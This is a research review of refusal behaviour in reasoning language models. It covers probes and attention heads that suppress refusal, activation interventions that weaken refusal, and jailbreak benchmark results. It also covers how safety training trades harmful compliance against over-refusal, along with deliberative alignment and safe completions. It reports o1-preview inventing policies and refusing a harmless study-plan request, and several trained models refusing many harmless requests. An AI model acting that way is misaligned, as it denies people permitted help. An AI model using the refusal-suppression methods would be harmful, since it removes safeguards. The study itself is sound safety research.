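Yin and colleagues trained a probe on last-token activations from a chat dataset to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers. They then applied it to every token of models' reasoning traces for harmful requests. In models that often gave harmful answers, including DeepSeek's distilled ones, the probe's refusal score rose and then stayed about as high as in safer models for most of the trace. It fell abruptly over the last few tokens, which are mostly the fixed markers that close the trace. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and the thinking version of Qwen3, had little or no cliff.

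To find the cause, Yin and colleagues gave the probe the output of one attention head at a time. A small number of heads, mostly in later layers, lowered the refusal score. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. The two smaller distilled models had started at 31% to 32% on JailbreakBench. The researchers note that switching off many heads can make a model's output break down, which might by itself reduce harmful answers. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads would help rule this out.

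They also used the cliff to choose training data. From 40,000 safety examples, they selected the 700 on which the refusal score fell most at the end of the reasoning trace. Training on these reduced the distilled Llama model's harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0%, compared with 2.5% after training on all 40,000. The other selection methods in their main comparison kept at least 5,600 examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether 700 random examples would have worked as well.

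Yin and colleagues interpret the high score during the trace as an intention to refuse, which the heads then suppress. But the two kinds of response used to train the probe differ in topic as well as in whether the model refuses. A high score may therefore mean only that the text is about something dangerous, or that the model has recognised the harm. Chat models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions, so a model could recognise harm throughout its trace without ever being about to refuse.

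The cause of the cliff may also lie earlier in the trace. Attention heads pass on information from earlier tokens, and Yin and colleagues suggest that the heads respond to something the model has already written. When the researchers cut the trace short, the cliff became smaller and the models refused more often, which fits this explanation.

*Why2Speak* (2026) found a similar late signal in a different task, where a model decides whether to act or abstain. For the first three quarters of the trace, a probe predicted the decision barely better than the text did, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68. At the end, its AUROC was 0.976. The paper warns that activations at the end may contain information copied from the written reasoning, so the probe's success there can't show that the stated reason existed before the model wrote it down.

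### Which findings can hold together

The four studies compare different things, and on mostly different models:

| Finding | Models | Requests | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace affects the outcome | Two distilled DeepSeek models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B | Harmful and borderline | Several traces for the same request |
| The first token predicts the outcome | Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B | Harmful ones that models find hard to refuse, and harmless ones | One response to each of many requests |
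| Refusal score drops at the first token | Three distilled DeepSeek models | Mainly plain harmful ones | A reasoning model and a chat model |
| Refusal score drops at the end | Distilled and RL-trained models | Harmful | Different points in a trace |

Differences between models explain little of the disagreement about the first token. Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart the activations of refusing and complying responses were at each point in the trace. In their four main models and five others, including the distilled Llama 8B model, the two groups were well separated at the first token and at the end, but close together in the middle.

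This pattern may fit the refusal cliff. If a model recognises the harm in most harmful requests, its refusal score will be high in the middle of the trace whether it later refuses or complies. The score would distinguish the two outcomes again at the end, where it falls only for responses that are about to comply.

Two claims about the same distilled Llama and Qwen models are harder to reconcile. Yang, Yu and colleagues describe refusal as collapsing at the first token, while Yin and colleagues describe an intention to refuse that lasts almost until the answer. The first study averaged its score over all layers, using directions taken from chat models, and the second used a probe on the last layer. Each may be right about its own score, but they can't both be right about what the model is going to do.

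Resampling provides evidence against a lasting intention to refuse. On the split requests, the first sentence of the distilled Llama model's trace often settled whether it would comply. When such a trace leads to a harmful answer, the model was already likely to comply long before the cliff, so a high refusal score in the middle of that trace can't mean that the model was about to refuse.

Ri and colleagues' claim that the trace is largely rationalisation after the fact is also too strong as a general description. It may be true of requests that a model always treats the same way. But on the split requests, different traces lead to different answers, so the trace does more than justify a choice the model has already made.

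### Predictable early and caused early

An outcome can be predictable early without having an early cause. A probe might learn that a model usually complies with requests for fiction, for example, even if the model decides halfway through each trace. To show that something early causes the outcome, researchers have to change it and see whether the outcome changes.

The experiments with fixed opening sentences and with the word "Safety" both showed large effects in distilled models. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect too, in reasoning models that take images as well as text. A separate safety model scored each step of the trace. The method rejected any step that scored too low and inserted the words "Wait, think safely" before the model tried again. On a set of attacks that use images,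 the rate of harmful answers from one model, R1-Onevision, fell from 69.1% to 5.7%.

Ghosal and colleagues then allowed these corrections only in the first few steps. In the three models they tested this way, corrections in the first three steps or fewer produced most of the improvement. Reminders to think again without any mention of safety didn't bring the traces above the safety threshold, so the interruption alone wasn't enough.

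These experiments show that early changes can change the outcome, but not that later ones would fail. To test that, Ghosal and colleagues would have needed to allow corrections only late in the trace. The experiment on attention heads doesn't isolate late changes either. Yin and colleagues chose the heads by their effect at the end of the trace, but seem to have switched them off for the whole response, which could have changed the reasoning too. The best evidence for late causes is the minority of switches in leaning that changed the final answers, and the gradual shift in GPT-OSS-20B.

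Safety training can also change how well the first token predicts the outcome. Ri and colleagues found that it predicted about as well as before after training on a model's own traces, as in ThinkSafe, but that the AUROC fell by 0.11 on average after training on traces from other sources, as in STAR-1. The number of switches with a real effect on the answer stayed about the same, so the drop doesn't mean the model had learned to decide by reasoning.

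### How much of the refusal direction carries over

In chat models, a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal. Reasoning models share some of this structure. Yang, Yu and colleagues used directions taken from chat models to steer two distilled reasoning models towards refusal. Harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 45% to 21% in the Llama model and from 59% to 27% in the Qwen model.

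Interventions on the activations can also weaken refusal in reasoning models, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found them less reliable than in chat models and more damaging to general ability. The reasoning models typically lost 5% to 30% of their score on harmless reasoning tests, so in these models the refusal direction seems to be less separate from the activations that reasoning depends on. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that a trace in which the model had already reasoned towards refusing partly counteracts the interventions.

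Yang, Meier and colleagues conclude that refusal in a reasoning model depends on both its activations and what it has written in its trace. Their evidence comes from one model, the distilled Llama 8B, and 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They noticed that its normal traces tend to stress ethical reasons for refusing, but did not test whether removing the sentences that give those reasons would change the answer.

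In chat models too, the text a model has already written helps sustain refusal, and much depends on whether the reply opens with a refusal. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence of the trace seems to play a similar role on requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with. Its refusal is shallow in much the same way as a chat model's, although the sentence that settles the outcome may not contain a refusal.

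## Refusal of harmless requests after safety training

If the opening of a trace can determine whether a model refuses, safety training that makes cautious openings more common may also make the model refuse harmless requests. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri and colleagues measured the rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal for six training methods on four reasoning models. None of the 24 combinations lowered both rates. At least six raised both, though some of those rises were tiny.

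### Six methods on four models

- **STAR-1:** SFT on 1,000 harmful requests with policy-based traces and refusals.
- **SafeKey:** the STAR-1 approach with extra training objectives centred on the "key sentence" where a trace turns towards a safe answer.
- **R1-ACT:** SFT on 959 harmful requests with very short traces and refusals.
- **ThinkSafe:** SFT on the model's own refusals and its own answers to harmless requests.
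- **RAPO:** SFT, then RL that rewards the model for matching the amount of safety analysis to the risk.
- **STAIR:** SFT on 20,000 examples, half about safety and half general, then three rounds of DPO on pairs of the model's own responses.

Ri and colleagues reused the requests from their comparison of answers with and without a reasoning trace. A fifth of the harmful requests came from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written attacks about weapons, terrorism and crime. All the harmless requests came from datasets built to provoke needless refusals, including the hard subset of OR-Bench.

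| Harmful compliance / over-refusal (%) | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| SafeKey | 56.3 / 28.0 | 52.7 / 33.5 | 71.0 / 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 / 37.8 | 53.5 / 39.2 | 54.6 / 46.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |
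| STAIR | 53.8 / 45.3 | 47.5 / 38.8 | 26.4 / 68.6 |

In Qwen3-8B, every method reduced harmful compliance and made over-refusal at least four times as common. The fourth model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, started at 70.6% harmful compliance and 21.2% over-refusal. All six methods raised its over-refusal rate to between 27.7% and 49.9%.

Ri and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly make a model more or less willing to refuse, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A simple calculation helps to check this. Suppose a model refuses a random share *p* of all requests. Its harmful compliance rate is then 1 − *p* and its over-refusal rate is *p*, so

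$$(1-p) + p = 1,$$

and the two rates add up to 100% however often it refuses. For Qwen3-8B the sum was 92.9% before training, so the model hardly distinguished these harmful requests from these harmless ones. It was 86.5% after STAR-1, 99.1% after STAIR, 75.5% after ThinkSafe and 69.7% after RAPO.

A change in willingness to answer can by itself cause part of such a fall, because a model that refuses almost nothing starts from an unfavourable position. Under the standard bell-curve model of such decisions, this change could have lowered Qwen3-8B's sum to about 83%. By that estimate, STAR-1 did not improve Qwen3-8B's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, while ThinkSafe and RAPO improved it somewhat. Ri and colleagues' conclusion is therefore a little too pessimistic about Qwen3-8B.

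RAPO's improvement didn't carry over to Phi-4-Reasoning or GPT-OSS-20B. After RAPO training, both models refused a larger share of the harmless requests than of the harmful ones. RAPO was designed around Qwen3's response format, so Ri and colleagues had to adapt it for these two models, which may have contributed to the poor result.

A short safety reminder can have as large an effect as safety training. When Ri and colleagues started Olmo-3-7B-Think's reasoning traces with "Let's think about safety first", without any training, its harmful compliance fell to 30.7% and its over-refusal rose to 49.1%. After STAR-1 training, the same model had 39.2% harmful compliance and 49.8% over-refusal, both worse than with the reminder.

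### When safety training makes a model less safe

Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on STAR-1 had the opposite effect, nearly tripling harmful compliance and cutting over-refusal by two thirds. OpenAI had already trained this model to reason about a safety policy, and the new examples may have displaced that training.

Results from the other methods partly support this explanation. GPT-OSS-20B became much less safe after STAR-1, SafeKey and R1-ACT, which all use traces from outside the model. It stayed about as safe or became safer after ThinkSafe and STAIR, which train at least partly on the model's own responses. How much the weights change may also matter, since STAR-1 and SafeKey adjust all of them. But R1-ACT uses LoRA, as ThinkSafe and STAIR do, and still doubled harmful compliance.

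SafeChain did similar damage to another model that was already fairly safe. Yang, Yu and colleagues trained three models on SafeChain and on STAR-1:

| (%) | Distilled Llama 8B | Distilled Qwen 7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT** | | | |
| Before training | 37.3 | 49.2 | 5.8 |
| After SafeChain | 33.6 | 41.2 | 38.3 |
| After STAR-1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| **Over-refusal, XSTest** | | | |
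| Before training | 5.2 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| After SafeChain | 3.6 | 12.8 | 4.8 |
| After STAR-1 | 25.2 | 41.6 | 44.8 |

After SafeChain training, all three models had a harmful compliance rate of 34% to 41%, although Qwen3-8B had started far lower. Lee and colleagues also saw harmful compliance rise in smaller Qwen3 models. Qwen3-4B's rate on StrongREJECT, for example, rose from 8.3% to 41.2%. SafeChain training probably makes a model handle harmful requests roughly as the DeepSeek model that wrote the traces does, so it improves safety only if the model was less safe than the DeepSeek model to begin with.

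Chen and colleagues also found that training on SafeChain, a set of long safety traces, made models refuse fewer harmless requests but gave them little protection against harmful ones. Training on R2D-R1, another such set, protected them well but often made them refuse substantially more harmless requests.

Most of the STAR-1 results also fit the idea that models move towards the behaviour in their training data. In the test by Ri and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning started far apart, but all three finished with 36% to 41% harmful compliance and 45% to 50% over-refusal. The exception, GPT-OSS-20B, ended up much less cautious than the other three, so it must also have lost some of the caution it had before.

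### Why the original papers report better results

Wang, Tu and colleagues report an average safety gain of 40% and a 1.1% loss in reasoning ability for STAR-1, but neither figure measures refusals of harmless requests. Lee and colleagues measured these refusals after ThinkSafe and found that the rate rose only from 1.2% to 2.0% in Qwen3-1.7B. Ri and colleagues found a rise from 6.0% to 44.6% in Qwen3-8B.

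Much of this gap comes from the choice of harmless requests. Lee and colleagues used XSTest, which is far easier than the sets in the other study. Before any extra training, GPT-OSS-20B refused 7.9% of XSTest requests but 58.1% of those in the hard part of OR-Bench, and Phi-4-Reasoning refused 11.1% and 45.8%. The other study's harmful requests were also harder. Qwen3-8B complied with 30.1% of StrongREJECT requests and 91.2% of those in FORTRESS.

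The studies also define harmful compliance differently. Ri and colleagues counted any answer to a harmful request that wasn't a refusal. Both Wang, Tu and colleagues and Yang, Yu and colleagues used Llama Guard, a classifier that detects unsafe content. If a user asks how to evade taxes and the model explains legal deductions, the answer can count as compliance under the first definition but as safe under the second. This probably explains much of the gap between Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance rates on StrongREJECT, which were 30.1% in one study and 5.8% in another.

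The choice of judge seems to affect measured over-refusal less than measured harmful compliance. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), two language models judged the responses of 21 open models. They largely agreed about over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance. Over-refusal rates can still differ widely between studies. Before safety training, the distilled Qwen 7B model refused 13.2% of harmless XSTest requests according to Yang, Yu and colleagues and 0.8% according to Zhang and colleagues. STAR-1 training raised the rate by similar amounts in the two studies, 28 and 33 percentage points.

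STAR-1's developers also started from different models, using DeepSeek's distilled models, which had a lot of room to improve. The starting model can't explain the over-refusal, because all three models in the study by Yang, Yu and colleagues, including two of these distilled models, became much more likely to refuse harmless requests after training on STAR-1.

Ri and colleagues didn't reproduce the original training exactly. For STAR-1, they used batches of 256 to 640 examples instead of 128, so the models received roughly 8 to 20 weight updates instead of about 40. For ThinkSafe, they trained for one pass through the data instead of three and used a different classifier to filter the responses. These changes may explain some of the poor results.

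### How far the weights move

Over-refusal on XSTest also varies between studies that used the same safety data. Lee and colleagues found that training on STAR-1 raised it from 0.8% to 6.8% in Qwen3-4B, while Yang, Yu and colleagues found a rise from 1.6% to 44.8% in Qwen3-8B. If anything, the larger model should be better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones. The difference may arise because Lee and colleagues trained with LoRA, which changed the weights less.

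SafeToken, a method by Yang, Yu and colleagues, changes even less. It trains only one artificial token, placed just before the reasoning trace, on 1,000 examples prepared the same way as STAR-1's. In Qwen3-8B, over-refusal was 11.2%, a quarter of the rate after full STAR-1 training. Harmful compliance on WildJailbreak was higher, at 16.4% versus 5.5%.

A small update can still make a model refuse harmless requests. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on DirectRefusal, also with LoRA, its average reasoning accuracy fell by less than a point, but its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 1.2% to 61.6%.

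Larger models refused fewer harmless requests after training on the same data. After DirectRefusal training, over-refusal was 83.6% in Qwen3-0.6B, 61.6% in the 1.7B model and 32.0% in the 4B model. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trend with STAR-1, after which a 7B model refused 34.0% of harmless XSTest requests and a 32B model refused 12.4%.

### Adding harmless examples

Every request in STAR-1 is harmful, so the dataset has no examples in which the model considers the risks and then helps. Zhang and colleagues tested adding harmless requests to the safety training data for the distilled Qwen 7B model. When they trained it on 1,000 safety examples alone, harmful compliance fell to between 1.3% and 2.0%, depending on the type of trace, but over-refusal reached as much as 54.7%. Adding 100 harmless requests kept over-refusal at or below 12.0%, but harmful compliance was higher, at 4.0%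 to 7.3%.

Because the 100 examples had long responses, they made up a larger share of the training text than of the training examples. They were 26% of the text when mixed with the Improved CoT examples and 48% when mixed with the much shorter Short CoT examples.

With the harmless examples included, the model trained on Improved CoT had lower rates than the STAR-1 version of both harmful compliance (6.7% compared with 18.7%) and over-refusal (6.7% compared with 34.0%). A method can therefore improve on another without trading one error for the other. But the comparison favours Improved CoT, because Zhang and colleagues took their harmless training examples from XSTest, which they also used to test over-refusal. They tested on different requests from the set, but a model may learn to recognise the set's style, so the benefit could be smaller on OR-Bench.

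Including harmless examples in safety training doesn't always prevent over-refusal. ThinkSafe and RAPO both include them, but Qwen3-8B still refused 44.6% of the harmless requests used by Ri and colleagues after ThinkSafe training and 35.0% after RAPO training. Research on chat models suggests that the effect of harmless examples depends on how closely they resemble the harmful ones.

### Refusal triggers in chat models

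Harmful requests contain many harmless words. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that refusal training links these words to refusal too. They remove the harmful parts of a harmful training request and call what remains a refusal trigger. One request in their data is for ways to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The trigger made from it is a request for ways to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

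To test the idea, they fine-tuned a Llama 3 chat model whose refusals someone had previously removed. The training minimised

$$\alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j),$$

where ℓ measures how poorly the model predicts a response. The first sum covers harmful requests with refusals, the second covers harmless requests with helpful answers, and α sets the balance between them. GPT-4o wrote the triggers and then reworded them so that they resembled the training requests less and less.

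| Share refused (%) | Before training | Refusals only (α = 1) | Mixed (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Same content in other words | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| One detail dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Several details dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The model trained on refusals alone refused nearly everything, so the mixed training gives more useful evidence. With mixed training, refusals became less common as the requests became less similar to the training data, as the theory predicts. But the reworded requests are also vaguer, and "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment" may simply sound more innocent than a request about a filing cabinet.

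In a separate test, Xue and colleagues compared the model's internal activations for harmless requests with those for the triggers. The harmless requests it refused were closer to the triggers than the harmless requests it answered. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a similar effect in chat models. Early in training, as Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to refuse harmful requests, it also became more likely to refuse requests that only looked harmful.

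The remedy that follows from the theory is to use the triggers themselves as the harmless examples. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general dataset.

| Llama 3 chat model (%) | Before training | Ordinary examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, hard part of OR-Bench | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Refused, GSM8K mathematics | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
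| Harmful compliance, SORRY-Bench | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched examples worked much better, although the model still refused most of the hard OR-Bench requests. Surprisingly, the model trained on 22,000 ordinary answers refused almost all the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Xue and colleagues point out that words such as "inject" and "drop" are risky in some contexts but routine in database code, but this doesn't explain the GSM8K refusals. When they used RL instead of SFT, the model trained with the ordinary examples refused no GSM8K problems but still refused 98.5% of the OR-Bench requests. The mathematics refusals may therefore depend on the training method, while the matched examples' advantage on OR-Bench appears with both methods.

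When Xue and colleagues trained on the less similar rewordings instead, harmful compliance fell from 8.0% to about 4%, but refusals of ordinary harmless requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%. Training on harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones therefore seems to make a model more likely to answer harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

The cause of over-refusal isn't settled, even for chat models. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing remedies do little to explain why a model trained on correctly labelled examples refuses harmless requests.

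### The same resource for both kinds of model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compare chat and reasoning models more directly in *FalseReject*. They collected about 16,000 requests that seem harmful but aren't. For the training requests, they wrote ordinary answers for chat models and answers with DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces for reasoning models. Each answer distinguishes a safe reading of the request from an unsafe one, helps with the safe one and explains the risks of the unsafe one.

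Five pretrained models were each fine-tuned both as chat models and as reasoning models. The chat models were trained on 12,000 examples from Tulu 3's SFT mix, and the reasoning models on 12,000 worked reasoning problems from OpenThoughts. Both kinds were trained with and without an additional 1,300 FalseReject examples.

| Without → with FalseReject (%) | Safe responses, StrongREJECT | Useful responses, hard part of OR-Bench |
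|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 99.4 → 100.0 | 53.3 → 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 44.7 → 99.7 | 97.8 → 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, chat | 99.4 → 99.7 | 44.6 → 64.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 38.3 → 100.0 | 98.3 → 100.0 |

FalseReject mainly reduced over-refusal in the chat models and mainly improved safety in the reasoning models. The models' other training data explains this difference better than the type of model does, because it left each kind with a different weakness to improve on. Tulu 3's SFT mix includes refusals, so the chat models had already learned to refuse. The reasoning models learned to reason from the OpenThoughts data, and those trained on it alone refused very little.

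The reasoning models' near-perfect scores may also overstate how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count "safe partial compliance", an answer that helps while avoiding harmful content, as a success for both kinds of request. A model could therefore score 100% on both by giving every request the same careful, two-sided answer. That may still be a good way to handle ambiguous requests. Ri and colleagues would probably have counted many of these answers to harmful requests as compliance.

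Tests of 29 models released in 2025 or earlier on harmless requests from FalseReject don't show a consistent effect of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 87.5% of the requests, more than any other model, but the reasoning models o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview complied less often than the average chat model. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B, a chat model, did each less than 1% of the time on OR-Bench, so a low rate of one error doesn't require a high rate of the other.

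### Whether the cause is the same

Reasoning models probably refuse harmless requests for largely the same reason as chat models: safety training links features of harmful requests to refusal and includes too few harmless requests with those features. Training only on harmful requests increases over-refusal in both kinds of model, and adding a small number of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones reduces it in both. Whether a reasoning model will refuse is also often predictable before it writes its reasoning trace, so surface cues may affect it much as they affect a chat model.

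None of these studies has tested refusal triggers in a reasoning model. Researchers could test this by removing the harmful parts from STAR-1's requests and giving the edited requests to a model trained on STAR-1. If the model refused them more often than equally harmless requests on other subjects, and refused less often as the wording differed more from the originals, the explanation would apply to reasoning models too.

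The way a reasoning trace begins is another possible cause of over-refusal. Starting Phi-4-Reasoning's trace with a sentence about safety raised its over-refusal rate from 38.5% to 71.9% without changing its weights or the request. When Yang, Yu and colleagues used SafePath to train the distilled Llama model to write the sentence itself, over-refusal on XSTest reached 74.8%, more than three times the rate when they only inserted the sentence. A cautious opening can therefore make a reasoning model treat a harmless request as suspect even if nothing in the request resembles the harmful training examples.

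## Training models to reason about a safety policy

Starting a reasoning trace with a sentence about safety tends to make a model more cautious with all requests, including harmless ones. OpenAI's deliberative alignment is meant to make the model more selective. It teaches a reasoning model the text of a safety policy and trains it to work out in its trace what the policy requires for each request. If reasoning can make a model better at judging which requests to refuse, rather than just more likely to refuse, the benefit should appear with this method.

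### Deliberative alignment step by step

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the method in December 2024 as a remedy for two weaknesses of chat models. A chat model has to answer at once, however difficult the request. It also learns the rules only indirectly, because earlier training methods use the written policy to label examples and never show the policy to the model. The new method has five steps:

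1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It takes requests sorted by category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and adds the policy for that category to the prompt. The model writes a trace that refers to the policy, and then an answer.
3. A judge model that can read the policy filters out poor responses.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, traces and answers.
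5. The model then goes through RL, in which a judge with access to the policy scores its responses.

Let *x* be a request, *s* the policy for its category, *z* a trace and *y* an answer. The helpful model π₀ writes *z* and *y* with the policy in its prompt, and the model in training, π_θ, learns to write them without it. Step 4 therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi_0(\cdot|s,x)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z,y\,|\,x)\right]$$

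over the examples that pass the filter. The policy *s* is missing from the second part, so the model can predict a trace that cites the rules only if it has learned them. ThinkSafe later used the same device with a one-sentence instruction to refuse in place of a policy.

No one has to write traces or answers by hand. The policy also covers requests that the model should answer, so step 2 prompts the model to decide whether to comply or refuse. STAR-1's policy-based examples don't cover such requests, which may help explain why training on those examples increases over-refusal.

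In OpenAI's ablations, SFT gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason about the policy and RL refined that reasoning, according to the paper's introduction as reprinted in *LLMs之o3*. An earlier OpenAI method for chat models, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), had a similar division between the two stages. Rules derived from a policy supplied part of the RL reward. A model that skipped the SFT examples and went straight to RL did well on safety but refused harmless requests more often.

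### How o1 compared with GPT-4o

OpenAI first used the method on o1. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time. An automatic grader checked whether each model's answers to harmful requests broke OpenAI's policy and whether the model refused harmless requests.

| (%) | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe answers** | | |
| Standard set | 1.0 | 0.0 |
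| Harder set | 28.7 | 8.0 |
| Toxic conversations with real users | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Requests with images | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| **Refusals of harmless requests** | | |
| Standard set | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| XSTest | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Requests with images | 52.0 | 4.0 |

On text requests, o1 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. None of the six methods tested by Ri and colleagues reduced both kinds of error on any of their models. The improvement on harmful requests is large, and o1-mini, a faster version of o1, gave unsafe answers at a similar rate, 6.8%, on the harder set. The improvement on harmless requests is much less certain. XSTest has 250 harmless requests, so if OpenAI used them all, GPT-4o refused 19 and o1 refused 15. On requests with images, o1 refused far fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o but gave unsafe answers more often.

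These figures show what OpenAI's whole process achieved in 2024, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning about a policy. GPT-4o differs from o1 in its general training as well as its safety training, and o1 also reasons about requests that have nothing to do with safety. The blogger thezvi says in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the adversarial prompts in OpenAI's tests were designed against models that didn't reason about policies, so the tests may understate how effective new prompts could be.

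Reasoning about rules can also cause needless refusals. OpenAI had GPT-4o check about 102,000 traces and answers from o1-preview, an early version of o1, for deception. GPT-4o flagged 180 responses. In 91 of these, or about 1 in 1,100 of all the responses checked, o1-preview had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. GPT-4o may have missed other needless refusals because it was looking for deception. In one example, a user wanted help with a study plan for a university application. The model reasoned that admissions essays were a form of assessment, compared its help to doping and refused.

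### Safe completions

OpenAI also used deliberative alignment for o3 and the open GPT-OSS models. In August 2025 it published a revised method, which it had used for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues for the change on the grounds that training a model to choose between complying and refusing makes its response depend too much on how the user words a request.

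Their example is a question about the electrical set-up for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge. When the question read like a technical exercise, o3 answered in full. When the user asked for the same information but opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 refused. The printed parts of the first trace contain only technical planning, while in the second trace o3 identifies the request as being about weapons and applies the policy. o3 knew the policy but failed to connect it with the first request.

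The new training asks whether the answer is safe, not whether the user seems malicious. In the SFT stage, the model learns to choose between answering directly, giving general information without operational details, and refusing while suggesting alternatives. In the RL stage, the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where *h* is how helpful the final answer is and *s* is how well it follows the policy, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness can come from doing what the user asked or from offering a useful alternative. With invented scores, the reward works like this:

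| Response to a request with both harmless and harmful uses | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One-line refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation without those details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A one-line refusal is safe but gets a low score, so training encourages the model to find something it can safely say. The scores depend only on the request and the final answer. This avoids training directly on the reasoning trace, which could teach the model to hide its reasoning.

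Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses on illicit topics as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

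Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from how helpfulness was defined. On malicious requests, the safe-completion version's average score rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but that scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with concrete alternatives a 3. The training also rewarded the same behavior that the grader scored as helpful. The human ratings are better evidence that users would prefer such answers.

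The failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 with thinking. These two models differ in many other ways, but the matched pair showed the same pattern.

Both models in the matched pair reason about a policy before answering, so the experiment shows the value of a better reward, not of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues do say that a rule to refuse anything resembling advice on wrongdoing suited early chat models, and that reasoning models can apply finer distinctions, but they didn't train a chat model with the same reward to test this.

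### Reinforcement learning on an open model

OpenAI keeps much of its training data and procedure private, so open recipes offer a better view of which parts matter. One such recipe is TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), from Kim and colleagues, who found that RL with reasoning gave a better balance than RL without it. TARS contains no written policy, so the model has to find useful safety reasoning by trial and error, starting from whatever it learned about ethics and safety in pretraining.

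The researchers started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model, and used supervised fine-tuning to train it on about 3,600 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to 1,000 harmful requests. They deliberately kept this stage short. A version trained with a higher learning rate and twice as many passes through the data reasoned more confidently, but it explored less during reinforcement learning and ended with a worse balance between safety and refusals.

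For RL they used 2,000 requests and varied the harmful share from 10% to 90%. The rest were ordinary instructions and requests from the easier part of OR-Bench, which sound harmful but aren't. For a harmful request, a moderation system scores the answer on several kinds of harm from 0 to 1. If *m* is the highest of these scores, the safety reward is

$$r_s = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m < 0.1\\ 1-m & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

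An answer with a highest score of 0.05 earns the full reward, and one with 0.4 earns 0.6. For a harmless request, a separate reward model scores how well the answer completes the task. In both cases, the reward is zero if the response lacks a properly marked trace.

Including harmless requests in training stops the model from refusing everything. In early runs on harmful requests alone, the reward soon reached its maximum and the responses became very short, because the model had learned to refuse without reasoning. It then refused harmless requests too. Once harmless requests were added, refusing them earned little reward, and the reasoning traces grew longer again. Adding the OR-Bench requests reduced refusals further without making the model less safe.

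Training on a larger share of harmful requests made the model safer, but it also shortened the model's reasoning and made it more likely to refuse harmless requests. Changing the share had little effect on models trained by SFT or DPO on the same requests. The 1.5-billion-parameter TARS model also had a better balance between the two errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, than Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model more than five times its size.

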